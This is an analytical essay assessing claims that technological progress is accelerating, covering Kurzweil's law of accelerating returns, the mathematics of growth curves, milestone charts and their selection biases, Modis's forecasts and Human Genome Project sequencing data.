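# Is progress accelerating across fields? Genomics, computing and forecasts of a singularity

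## What the claim of accelerating progress says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or predict. Forecasts of it often rest on the claim that progress has been speeding up in every field. Most of the examples come from computing and from genomics, the study of complete sets of DNA. A dollar buys far more calculation than it did a few decades ago, and a single laboratory can now do genomic work that once took an international project. Advocates add that progress in one field has begun to speed up progress in others, as when faster computers speed up biological research.

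The idea of accelerating progress predates most of the evidence for it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The best-known advocate today is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early software for reading printed text. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns", the version of the idea that critics usually attack, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and set it out at length in a 2001 essay.

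### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts with biological evolution, which Kurzweil treats as a process where each stage supplies the tools for the next. DNA provided a way to record designs and experiment on them, so later changes came faster than earlier ones. He sees technology as continuing the same process. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, then used those computers to design better ones.

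Spending creates another feedback loop, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful. Kurzweil says this loop produces a "second level" of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows.

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. He claims that another method takes over when the old one stalls, so the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gave the example of the vacuum tube. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking tubes to get more computing for the money, until they could shrink them no further and still hold a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios. He thinks that as a method matures, research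 money typically flows to possible replacements, and one of them is usually already working somewhere.

The mechanism depends heavily on this step, which is also its least secure part. Feedback explains why better tools help engineers look for a successor, but not why one must exist or arrive on time. Kurzweil bases those claims on the historical record, chiefly the four earlier handovers he counts in computing.

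Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at the rate of 2000 would take only 25 years, and the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth. These figures are right if each decade is counted at the speed reached at its end. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times then add up to 100 years of progress. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the century's worth takes about 30 years and the total for the twenty-first century is roughly 15,000. This difference matters far less than whether the rate doubles every decade, and no instrument measures "the overall rate of technical progress". Kurzweil took the figure from the spacing of events on a chart of milestones that runs from early life to the computer.

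### Four kinds of growth

Kurzweil uses "accelerating" in two senses. In the 2001 essay he derives a plain exponential and describes it as a formula for "accelerating" returns, a "regular Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). The word fits in the sense that a quantity growing by the same percentage each year adds more every year, though its doubling time stays constant. In the stricter sense, "accelerating" means that the percentage growth rate itself rises, which is a much stronger claim.

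| Pattern | Example | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 in successive years | Always one year |
| Acceleration | 100, 110, 132, 172, 240 in successive months (growth of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%) | Shortens |
| Hyperbolic growth | 1 at the start, 2 after 2 years, 4 after 3 years, 8 after 3.5 years, 16 after 3.75 years | Halves each time, so the formula reaches infinity at year 4 |
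| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91 in successive years | About one year at first; past 50, the quantity never doubles again |

One equation describes both exponential and hyperbolic growth. In it, a quantity A changes at the rate k × A^r, where k is a constant. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic row in the table follows A = 4/(4 − t), for which r = 2.

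That row also matches a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, retold in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI. In it, AI systems do all the work needed to keep computer speeds doubling. Each doubling makes these systems work twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the entire infinite series fits into four years.

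In the equation with A^r, which economists often use, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations allow faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite. If the rate of change is proportional to A × log A, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, giving a double exponential, but the quantity is finite at every date. The 10%, 20%, 30% series, an example from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also stays finite, growing roughly as e^(0.05t²) if continued indefinitely. The paper also describes a physical obstacle to infinite growth. Feedback comes in rounds, and each round takes time. Unless the rounds shrink towards zero length quickly enough, only finitely many fit before any given date, so the quantity stays finite however much each round improves it.

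Kurzweil's own equations fall in this middle ground. They appear in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He first assumes that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the stock of relevant knowledge, W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to V. These assumptions yield only steady exponential growth. To get acceleration, he adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially on its own, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N × V. Knowledge then follows a double exponential, W = W₀ × exp(c × e^(gt)), where g is the growth rate of spending and c is a constant. By his estimate, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end, which fits this model. He rejects hyperbolic growth because he finds infinite knowledge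 hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) questioned why spending should grow at its own fixed pace rather than respond to the growth of knowledge. He noted that with any such response, the equations would reach infinity in finite time after all. All of the model's acceleration comes from growth in spending (N), so if spending stopped growing, the doubling time would stop shrinking and growth would become a steady exponential.

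The S-curve has a ceiling, K. Its rate of change is r × (K − X) × X, where X is the quantity and r is now a constant. While X is small, K − X barely changes and growth looks exponential. As X approaches K, both K − X and the rate of change shrink towards zero. The early part of an S-curve is therefore very hard to tell from an exponential, especially in noisy data. After four years, the S-curve in the table has reached 14 and the steady exponential has reached 16.

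The patterns are easier to tell apart on a chart with evenly spaced years along the bottom and powers of ten up the side. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, acceleration curves upwards, and an S-curve rises and then flattens. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil says that forecasters can validly extend only the straight line on this kind of chart.

### Why a steady exponential has no knee

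Kurzweil has placed the singularity near the "knee of the curve", the stage at which "events erupt at an increasingly furious pace" (quoted in *Is it time to retire futurism?*, TechTalks, 2022), but a steady exponential has no such stage.

If a quantity doubles every year, each value is 32 times the value five years earlier, so a chart drawn five years later has the same shape if its vertical axis covers a range 32 times as large. The latest value is also always larger than all the earlier ones combined. For example, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is 15, and the next value is 16. An observer in any year therefore sees a long flat past and a steep present. *Singularity is near* (amitp, 2005) reproduces a blog comment in which the investor Steve Jurvetson made this point. If the data are plotted again five years later, the apparent knee in the curve will have moved forward five years.

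An exponential curve also never reaches infinity. After n doublings, the quantity is 2^n times its starting value, which is finite for every n. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, pointed out that such growth is ordinary. A bank account at 1% interest grows exponentially and doubles in about 70 years. Computing is remarkable because its exponential growth is so fast.

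Kurzweil answers that the consequences of growth change even though the curve keeps the same shape. When the internet went from 10 million nodes to 80 million, Kurzweil wrote, the curve looked just as it had a decade earlier, but the effect on the world was far greater. This seems right, but it defines the knee by a technology's effects rather than by the mathematics of its growth. Whether a technology crosses some threshold of usefulness depends on what people can do with it at that level, which can't be determined from the growth curve.

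An S-curve, however, can have something like a knee. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) defined the knee as the stage where growth begins to look explosive, and calculated that it comes no later than about 13% of the way to the curve's ceiling. In a later book chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he estimated that a technology at its knee has only about a tenfold increase left.

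### Three meanings of singularity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

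*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is mainly about a limit to prediction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected superhuman minds to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and called their arrival a point "where our models must be discarded". He argued that people can't forecast what such minds would do, any more than an animal can forecast human affairs. He adopted Good's feedback loop as the cause of the singularity, but the term itself refers to our inability to predict what follows.

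In Kurzweil's singularity, people merge with the machines they have made. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that this will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. In the 2001 essay he conceded that growth rates would remain finite and that the break in history would look abrupt only from a present-day human standpoint. Unlike Vinge, he thought it possible to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. According to The Technium, the blog of the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil applied Vinge's metaphor beyond AI to most kinds of innovation driven by information. This turned a thesis about intelligent machines into one about progress in general.

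Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, observed that the modest versions of these meanings support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who held that no one can forecast past that point, and Good, who expected machine researchers to speed progress up beyond the old trend. Sandberg counted nine meanings, including one in which the singularity is the midpoint of an S-curve, after which progress slows. Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun, and whether they were right depends heavily on which meaning they had in mind.

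### The argument in four premises

Kurzweil doesn't set out his case as a numbered argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Key measures of technology grow exponentially or faster.
2. The pattern holds across fields.
3. The fields converge, so that gains in one speed up the others.
4. The trends last long enough to bring about a singularity.

The premise that growth is exponential or faster is the easiest to test. A long series of measurements, made the same way throughout, supports it if the doubling time stays constant or shortens, and counts against it if the doubling time lengthens. But a steady exponential satisfies the premise without giving any evidence of acceleration. Steady exponentials are also common, so finding another one shouldn't change anyone's view much.

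To support the claim about all fields, an investigator has to choose the fields before looking at their results. Ten more examples of exponential improvement add little if nobody reports the failures. A major field that stalls for decades would count against the broad claim. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law applies to "all of technology", but that it can be measured precisely in information-based technologies. A claim limited to those technologies is more plausible but harder to refute, because a defender can always decide that a stalled field was never an information technology.

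Kurzweil also relies heavily on convergence, which gets less attention than the growth curves. He wrote that the singularity results from the interaction of many technological revolutions, not from computing alone. Good evidence for this would be a field that improved faster after adopting another field's tools, both in intermediate products like data and in results people want, such as effective medicines. The premise would look weak if one input became a million times cheaper but a slower step kept the final results coming at the old pace.

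The premise about duration is the hardest to assess because it concerns the future. Kurzweil argued that computation has physical limits but that they won't constrain it this century. Modis replied that every natural process that starts out exponential turns out to be an S-curve. This is hard to dispute over the very long run, but it doesn't specify when growth will slow. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve) collects forecasts that wrongly assumed growth would soon slow. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that solar installation would level off, but it kept growing. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to AI capabilities, and the next model released departed from the predicted path.

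So evidence on duration has to come from particular cases. A successor technology that is already improving as the old one slows supports Kurzweil, and a slowdown with no successor in sight counts against him. Vinge expected a slowdown of this kind if no singularity was coming. The performance of computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that measurements over a few years or decades can't prove that growth is heading for a mathematical infinity, because the answer depends on how the process behaves at levels it hasn't reached yet.

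Kurzweil's forecast depends on all four premises. Good's depends on much less, because one feedback loop in AI research could produce an intelligence explosion even if aviation and medicine stopped advancing. Sandberg made the same distinction. Charts of past progress can be evidence about a singularity that grows out of a long historical trend, but they probably can't confirm or refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. Refuting the historical argument would therefore not refute Good's, and confirming it would add little support.

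### Selective accounting

A general pattern of acceleration can be real, or it can come from the choice of what to count. Selective accounting takes four forms:

- Events: a list of great inventions will bunch up towards the present if its compilers remember recent inventions better than old ones.
- Fields: DNA sequencing sped up, but the rapid rise in the top speed of aircraft and spacecraft ended once rockets reached space, an example from *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.
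- Measures: chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line by Elo rating, the standard score for players, and exponentially by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.
- Periods: world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, and faster than exponentially over a much longer span, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked in a comment on Felten's post.

None of this requires bad faith. Both descriptions of chess are true, because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. Nobody can say whether chess programs improve exponentially without a reason to prefer one scale. Sandberg noted a further bias, which is that people who expect a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that contain one. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins published an equation, based on five data points, for the dates of great shifts in human thought, and it converges on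 2053.

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil's trends were real or a game of connect-the-dots on an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that the trends grow clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from around 1901 with better price-performance than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can add a machine to the chart, and its speed and price don't depend on who adds it. The answer doesn't carry over to milestones, because somebody has to decide whether the printing press counts as one event or several, and a longer list made by the same people may repeat the same bias.

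Critics who cite aircraft speed are also using a hand-picked example, just as proponents are when they cite DNA sequencing. The stall in aircraft speed is enough to refute the claim that every field is speeding up, but it doesn't show how common such stalls are. Estimating that would require a sample of fields selected by a rule that doesn't depend on whether their progress sped up.

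## The chart of milestones from early life to the computer

The broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart of turning points in the history of life and technology, which Kurzweil (2005) called "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its points lie close to a straight line from the origin of life to the personal computer. Along that line, the time to the next event shrinks from billions of years to 14 years. The events span biology, language, farming and electronics, so the chart seems to show that progress is accelerating across fields.

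### How Kurzweil drew the chart

For each event, the horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes run in powers of ten, making this a log-log chart. The notes to *Countdown to Singularity* cite journal articles on fossils for many of the older dates, and an encyclopedia and the Computer History Museum's timeline for recent ones. Most of the dates therefore have a proper source, but that doesn't show that the events were well chosen.

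The GitHub user inspired12 posted a copy of the data in *Countdown to Singularity (Log and Linear)*. The data has 22 events, and the table shows eight of them.

| Event | Age (years) | Gap to next event (years) | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 65% |
| Cambrian explosion (new animal body plans) | 550 million | 220 million | 40% |
| Apes (superfamily Hominoidea) | 32.5 million | 25.5 million | 78% |
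| Spoken language | 1 million | 700,000 | 70% |
| Agriculture | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Printing, experimental method | 550 | 325 | 59% |
| Computer | 65 | 38 | 58% |
| Personal computer | 27 | 14 | 52% |

The ages span eight powers of ten, yet each of the 22 gaps is between 40% and 78% of the event's age. A line from the first point to the last has a slope of 1.01, and a slope of exactly 1 would mean the gap is proportional to the age.

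### Fifteen lists that share their sources

Another chart in the book plots events from 15 lists, whose sources include *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more but follow much the same slope. The similar slope would be good evidence against selective accounting if 15 people had drawn up their lists independently.

Modis, who had collected the data for his own research, wrote that only 12 of the 15 lists were independent. One came to him without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and he said that the other 12 lists had heavily biased both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil's 15 also include a list of 28 events whose dates match the consensus that Modis had derived from the pooled data, so the chart includes a summary of the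 evidence as if it were additional evidence.

Most of the lists cover only part of the range, because specialists listed events in their own subjects. According to Modis, only Sagan's list came with dates and ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. It comes from his "cosmic calendar", which compresses 15 billion years into one year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years.

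The spacing of events in Sagan's list follows the units of his calendar. Between 570 million and 210 million years ago, the list has nine gaps in a row of exactly 40 million years, or about one event per calendar day. From the first Sumerian and Egyptian dynasties to the present, it has ten gaps of 400 to 500 years, or about one event per calendar second. The only dated list that covers everything therefore shows no acceleration within recorded history. This isn't evidence that history moved at a steady pace, because the calendar's format set the spacing.

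### Why the line comes out straight

The main objection to the chart is that a list can produce the straight line whatever happened in history. Suppose a compiler keeps the same number of events, n, for every tenfold range of age: n from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, n from between 10,000 and 100,000 years ago, and so on. If the events are evenly spread on the logarithmic axis, each is q = 10^(1/n) times as old as the next one. An event of age T is then followed by one of age T/q, so the gap is

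T − T/q = T × (1 − 1/q).

The factor (1 − 1/q) is the same for every event, so the gap is proportional to the age, T. Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(T) + log(1 − 1/q), a straight line with a slope of 1. Changing n moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

With two events per tenfold, q is the square root of 10, or about 3.16, and each gap is 68% of the age:

| Age (years) | Gap to next event (years) |
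|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 684,000 |
| 316,000 | 216,000 |
| 100,000 | 68,400 |
| 31,600 | 21,600 |
| 10,000 | 6,840 |

Kurzweil's own list has between two and four events in each tenfold range, with an average of 2.6. From that average, the formula predicts gaps of about 59% of the earlier event's age, and the median gap in his data is 58%. The prediction depends only on the number of entries and the ages of the oldest and youngest. In any list of 22 events that starts 3.7 billion years ago and ends 27 years ago, each event has to be about 2.4 times as old as the next, on average.

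A chart can have the same number of events in each tenfold span of time before the present for two different reasons. Great events may have come faster and faster, or notable events may have happened at a steady rate and people forgot most of them. At a rate of one a year, for example, there would have been 900 events between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and 9,000 between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago. If compilers picked two from each period, their chart would look the same as the one above, even though the rate of events had not changed.

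The chart also can't have any points above the diagonal, because the next event on a list has already happened, so a gap can never be longer than the age of the event before it. The *Britannica* list has "Present" as its final entry, which gives modern humans, dated to 100,000 years ago, a gap of 99,999 years.

Even so, technology almost certainly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. Early humans made much the same kinds of stone tool for hundreds of thousands of years, and forgotten inventions can't explain the apparent lack of change, because the tools survive. The chart adds little to this evidence. A forecast of a singularity depends much more on how the pace has changed over the last few centuries, for which the chart has only a handful of points.

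### The choice of ancestors and inventions

Lanier used spaceflight to illustrate his charge that Kurzweil had chosen his milestones arbitrarily. A pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and several failed Mars missions, then project that space exploration will wind down. Lanier thought this extrapolation meaningless but essentially similar to Kurzweil's. He also objected that Kurzweil had put the Cambrian explosion and modern inventions on one curve, as if they were the same kind of thing.

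The biologist PZ Myers made a sharper version of this criticism. Kurzweil counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as milestones on the way to technology. Myers replied that biologists could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, which suggests that most of the chart would look much the same if it traced cows instead of humans.

The data support Myers. Seven of the 22 events are successive ranks in the classification of modern humans: class Mammalia, the primates, superfamily Hominoidea, family Hominidae, genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group is part of the one before it and therefore younger, and all seven must fall between the first mammals and today. For almost any living mammal, the origins of successive ranks would get closer to the present in the same way.

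Kurzweil follows the human lineage because he sees technology as continuing the evolution that produced a technology-making species. Human ancestry is therefore relevant to where technology came from, but it is weaker evidence of a general law because Kurzweil picked this lineage knowing how it turned out.

### What older lists would show

Comparing milestone lists from different centuries could distinguish real acceleration from a tendency to forget older events. If events are speeding up towards a singularity, lists from 1500, 1800 and 2000 should all converge on roughly the same future date. If recent milestones look crowded only because older ones have been forgotten, each list should converge on the date it was written.

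In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed 2040 as a convergence date but also doubted it. He counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The intervals keep halving through ancient Greece, printing in China, the Renaissance and the steam engine, down to the first commercial computers at one lifetime and the personal computer and the web at half a lifetime. He allowed an error of about 10% in each date.

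Even if the pattern is real, the permitted error of 10 percent makes most of the list useless for dating the convergence. Schmidhuber was writing in 2006, 34 years before the predicted date of 2040. For any event more than 340 years before 2040, the permitted error exceeds 34 years. Events before about 1700 therefore fit a convergence in 2006 about as well as one in 2040, so the forecast depends on the last few entries.

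Schmidhuber told readers to treat the list with caution. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked out patterns that suited him. He also suggested a general rule, that a society may give equal memory to periods that double in length as it looks further back. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. This rule would also produce a constant number of milestones for each tenfold increase in time before the present. He thought it might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

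He noted that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all contemporary, and then imagined one writing in 1525. Western printing had begun around 1444, Europeans had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had followed 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would shrink to zero by 1540.

Lanier recalled a similar example from his childhood. In the 1960s, a person could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights, women's liberation and gay rights, and found moral progress heading for a singularity around 1969. Both examples give only weak support to the memory explanation, because Schmidhuber invented his historian and Lanier put his list together three decades later. A proper test needs lists written in earlier centuries, and Kurzweil's 15 lists include none.

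### Extending the line to the present

Kurzweil's chart stops with the personal computer. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about the prospects for AI, complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years earlier. He extended the line to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

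The data allow a rough check on Drum's pencil line. The last gap, 14 years, implies an unlisted event 13 years before the chart's present. If the average spacing had continued, five more events would have followed, about 5 years, 2 years, 11 months, 4 months and 8 weeks before the present. Each would have been a turning point as important as the computer, but nobody seems to have noticed any of the five.

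Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, because this kind of logarithmic time axis can't go into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that the process had accelerated in the past. He is right that the axis can't go into the future, since it measures years before the present and the present lies infinitely far along it. But Drum had extended the line only through years that had already happened. Kurzweil needs to explain why the pattern failed after the 1970s if it had held since the origin of life. If the pattern reflects only the spacing of the listed milestones, the chart doesn't show past acceleration either.

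For forecasting, Kurzweil prefers a chart with an ordinary time axis, showing how long the public took to adopt the telephone, television, the mobile phone and other communication technologies. This is an improvement because adoption is easier to measure than historical importance, but the chart has a milder form of the same problem. A technology invented ten years before the chart was made can appear on it only if the public adopted it within those ten years. Recent technologies that are adopted slowly are therefore missing, which makes recent adoption look faster than it is.

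In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), Kelly reprinted Drum's version and concluded that a singularity appears at the right-hand edge of such a chart no matter when someone draws it. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin would have found one in 1800, and that people could have found one when cities first appeared.

Kelly mistakes the straight line for exponential growth, but a straight line on a log-log chart is a power law. If events came at an exponentially growing rate, the gaps between them would take the same number of years to halve each time. On Kurzweil's chart, halving took more than a billion years at the beginning and less than 30 at the end. Unlike an exponential, this power law has a special date, because it describes hyperbolic growth, in which the rate of events becomes infinite at age zero. Kelly was right that this date moves with the observer, but not for the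 reason he gave. It moves because the horizontal axis counts years back from whenever the compiler draws the chart.

The example of Franklin (who had died in 1790) depends on what he would have put on his list. If he had used Kurzweil's events up to 1800, his chart would have looked less dramatic than Kurzweil's. Printing would have been about 345 years old, and the only later event, the Industrial Revolution, would have come 325 years after it, a gap equal to 94% of printing's age. To see a singularity in 1800, Franklin would have needed to add eighteenth-century events that Kurzweil leaves out. He probably would have, which is the point of the memory objection, but Kelly assumed this without showing it.

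In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said his metaphor for the singularity was a black hole's event horizon, a boundary past which it is hard to see, rather than infinity. His reply doesn't explain why the line should be evidence of anything beyond the choices of whoever compiled the milestones.

### Modis's count of milestones

Modis used the same data to argue against a singularity. In a 2002 study, he pooled 302 events from the lists and identified 28 milestones from clusters in time. They begin with the Big Bang and end in 1995 with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

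To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the number of years until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The change at each milestone is therefore a constant divided by the gap to the next one, so the calculation uses only the milestones' dates. He gave the results in "arbitrary units", but the values in his forecasts are, apart from rounding, 1 divided by the gap in years.

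Modis fitted two curves to these values. On the exponential curve, change grows by a constant factor with each milestone, so the milestones come ever closer together. This curve put new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The other curve was bell-shaped, which is the shape of an S-curve's growth rate, and put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

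By 2012 Modis could see no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in 2022), he reported that five new milestones should have appeared by then under the exponential trend, but none had.

This counts against the exponential curve, with two reservations. Modis himself had said that the curve's date for the singularity could easily be wrong by more than 20 years. The person who drew up the list also decided that nothing since 1995 belonged on it, and someone who would have included the smartphone or gene editing would have reported a different score.

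Three years later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. This time he considered only human history, with 14 milestones since people first controlled fire, and forecast the next one between 2050 and 2052.

The new data are no more independent than the old, although he wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in search of a less subjective list. He reused three earlier lists, including one he had helped write, and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. ChatGPT was trained on published text, probably including popular histories that contain the same events. Four scientists suggested a few additions after he showed them the list.

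Modis's bell-shaped curve predicted a milestone ten years after AI arrived, and the exponential predicted one 14 years before. Schmidhuber's halving series did better. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007) put its next point around 2020, when he expected many computers to have more raw computing power than a human brain. But one successful prediction is little evidence for the series, and Schmidhuber himself suspected it was an illusion.

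Modis's new list doesn't yet show a slowdown either. Since the Renaissance, the gaps between its milestones have been 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Each is shorter than the last, including the gap before AI. He predicts another gap of 27 to 29 years and then one of 35 to 40, so all of the lengthening is still a prediction. By his own account, the milestones since the Renaissance largely determine the curve, so its three constants are estimated mainly from five known gaps.

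### Are all the milestones equally important?

Modis defends the assumption of equal importance as an approximation because, he argues, every milestone on the final list is of the "utmost" importance. This is hard to accept given the older list of 28, which weights the first orangutan the same as the origin of life, and techniques for starting fire the same as the Industrial Revolution.

Assuming that all milestones are equally important also affects the result. The milestone before the internet combines nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the transistor, the Second World War and Sputnik, and it lasted 44 years. The internet milestone lasted 28 years. If the two were equally important, the internet brought 57% more change per year. If the internet was only half as important, it brought about 21% less. The rate of change falls between the two milestones if the internet was less than 64%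 as important as the earlier one, and nobody can measure importance that precisely.

Adding entries has an equally large effect, increasing the calculated change wherever the compiler adds them. If Modis had included a milestone in 2009, halfway between the internet and AI, the change he attributes to the internet would have doubled, though nothing about the internet would be different.

His method of finding clusters may also create some of the pattern. He sorted events into time bins that widen geometrically towards the past. Two events in the same bin can't show up as separate milestones, so the smallest possible gap between milestones grows with age. This limits how many milestones can appear in the distant past, however many events happened then.

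Modis tested whether lesser events distort the dates. He repeated the 2025 analysis with only the 56 of his 128 events that had at least two mentions in the data, and the predicted date of the next milestone moved by just two years. This result is somewhat reassuring about minor events, but it doesn't test the assumption that milestones are equally important, because he made that assumption in both analyses. A second mention also means little when the lists borrow from one another.

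He had raised the memory objection himself in his 2012 chapter, despite its editor's "vehement objections". Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the internet was. He wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones.

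In 2025 he answered that people are unlikely to forget events of the highest importance, especially over the few centuries that matter most to his curve. That is a fair reply about forgetting, but the opposite error, counting recent events as milestones too readily, is harder to rule out. A possible example is his newest milestone, which he labels "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

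Modis also argued that people recognised most milestones immediately, so recent lists probably haven't missed any. AI fits this claim poorly, because in 2012, when he saw no candidate for the next milestone, neural networks were already winning image-recognition contests with the methods that led to the systems of 2023.

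## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the roughly 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. Anyone can measure its progress by counting bases, whereas a milestone chart depends on somebody's judgement of what matters. The project began in 1990 with a planned cost of about $3 billion and a deadline of 2005, and its laboratories put their results in public databases. Its leaders announced a draft in June 2000 and declared the work complete in April 2003. Kurzweil has often used the project to show how exponential growth surprises people who expect linear progress.

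### One percent at halfway

Kurzweil (2007) gave the fullest version in a talk. In 1989, he said, scientists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome, and the mainstream doubted that anyone could do the rest in 15 years. Seven and a half years into the project they had finished 1%, and the sceptics felt vindicated. But the total was doubling every year, and it reached 100% after seven more doublings.

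Seven doublings turn 1% into 128%, and about 6.6 are enough to reach 100%. At one doubling a year, a project that was 1% complete after seven and a half years would finish just over 14 years in, about a year early. Kurzweil wrote in *Expect exponential progress*, in The Christian Science Monitor, that the Human Genome Project finished two years early, which doesn't quite fit. The midpoint of its 15-year schedule was the spring of 1998, five years before the finish, and five doublings turn 1% into only 32%. Either the completed share doubled faster than once a year, or the laboratories had done more than 1% by the midpoint.

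The sceptics' position is also unclear. In a talk reported as *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), they thought they were being proved right at year 10, the year of the draft. In *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, they are biochemists who had spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the whole to take a century or more. At that rate, the whole genome would take 10,000 years, so anyone who expected a century was already assuming that the work would go a hundred times faster.

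### What the databases held

The best check on the halfway figure comes from JASON (1997), a group of scientists who advise the US government. They reported 80 million bases of human sequence in November 1997, or 2.7% of the genome. Another count was only 84 million by February 1998, so about 3% of the genome had been sequenced at the halfway point. The share had probably passed 1% in 1996 or early 1997.

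JASON took its figure from a tally kept by a graduate student at the University of Washington, who later continued it in Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?* (2006). The table combines that tally with other counts and includes only "finished" sequence, which the National Human Genome Research Institute (2003) defined as having fewer than one error per 10,000 bases and no gaps that current technology could close.

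| Date | Finished bases | Share of genome |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | about 40 million | 1.3% |
| November 1997 | 80 million | 2.7% |
| October 1998 | 180 million | 6% |
| March 2000 | 571 million | 19% |
| June 2000 | about 720 million | 24% |
| April 2003 | about 2.85 billion | 92% |
| March 2006 | 2.86 billion | 92% |
| 2022 | 3.12 billion | 100% |

The first two rows suggest a doubling in six months, but Strategic Genomics' *Methods* describes the May 1997 count as the least reliable. From November 1997 to April 2003, the total grew about 36-fold, doubling every 13 months. So Kurzweil had the growth rate nearly right, but his halfway figure was too low by a factor of about three. The correction strengthens his argument, because five yearly doublings from 3% give 96%.

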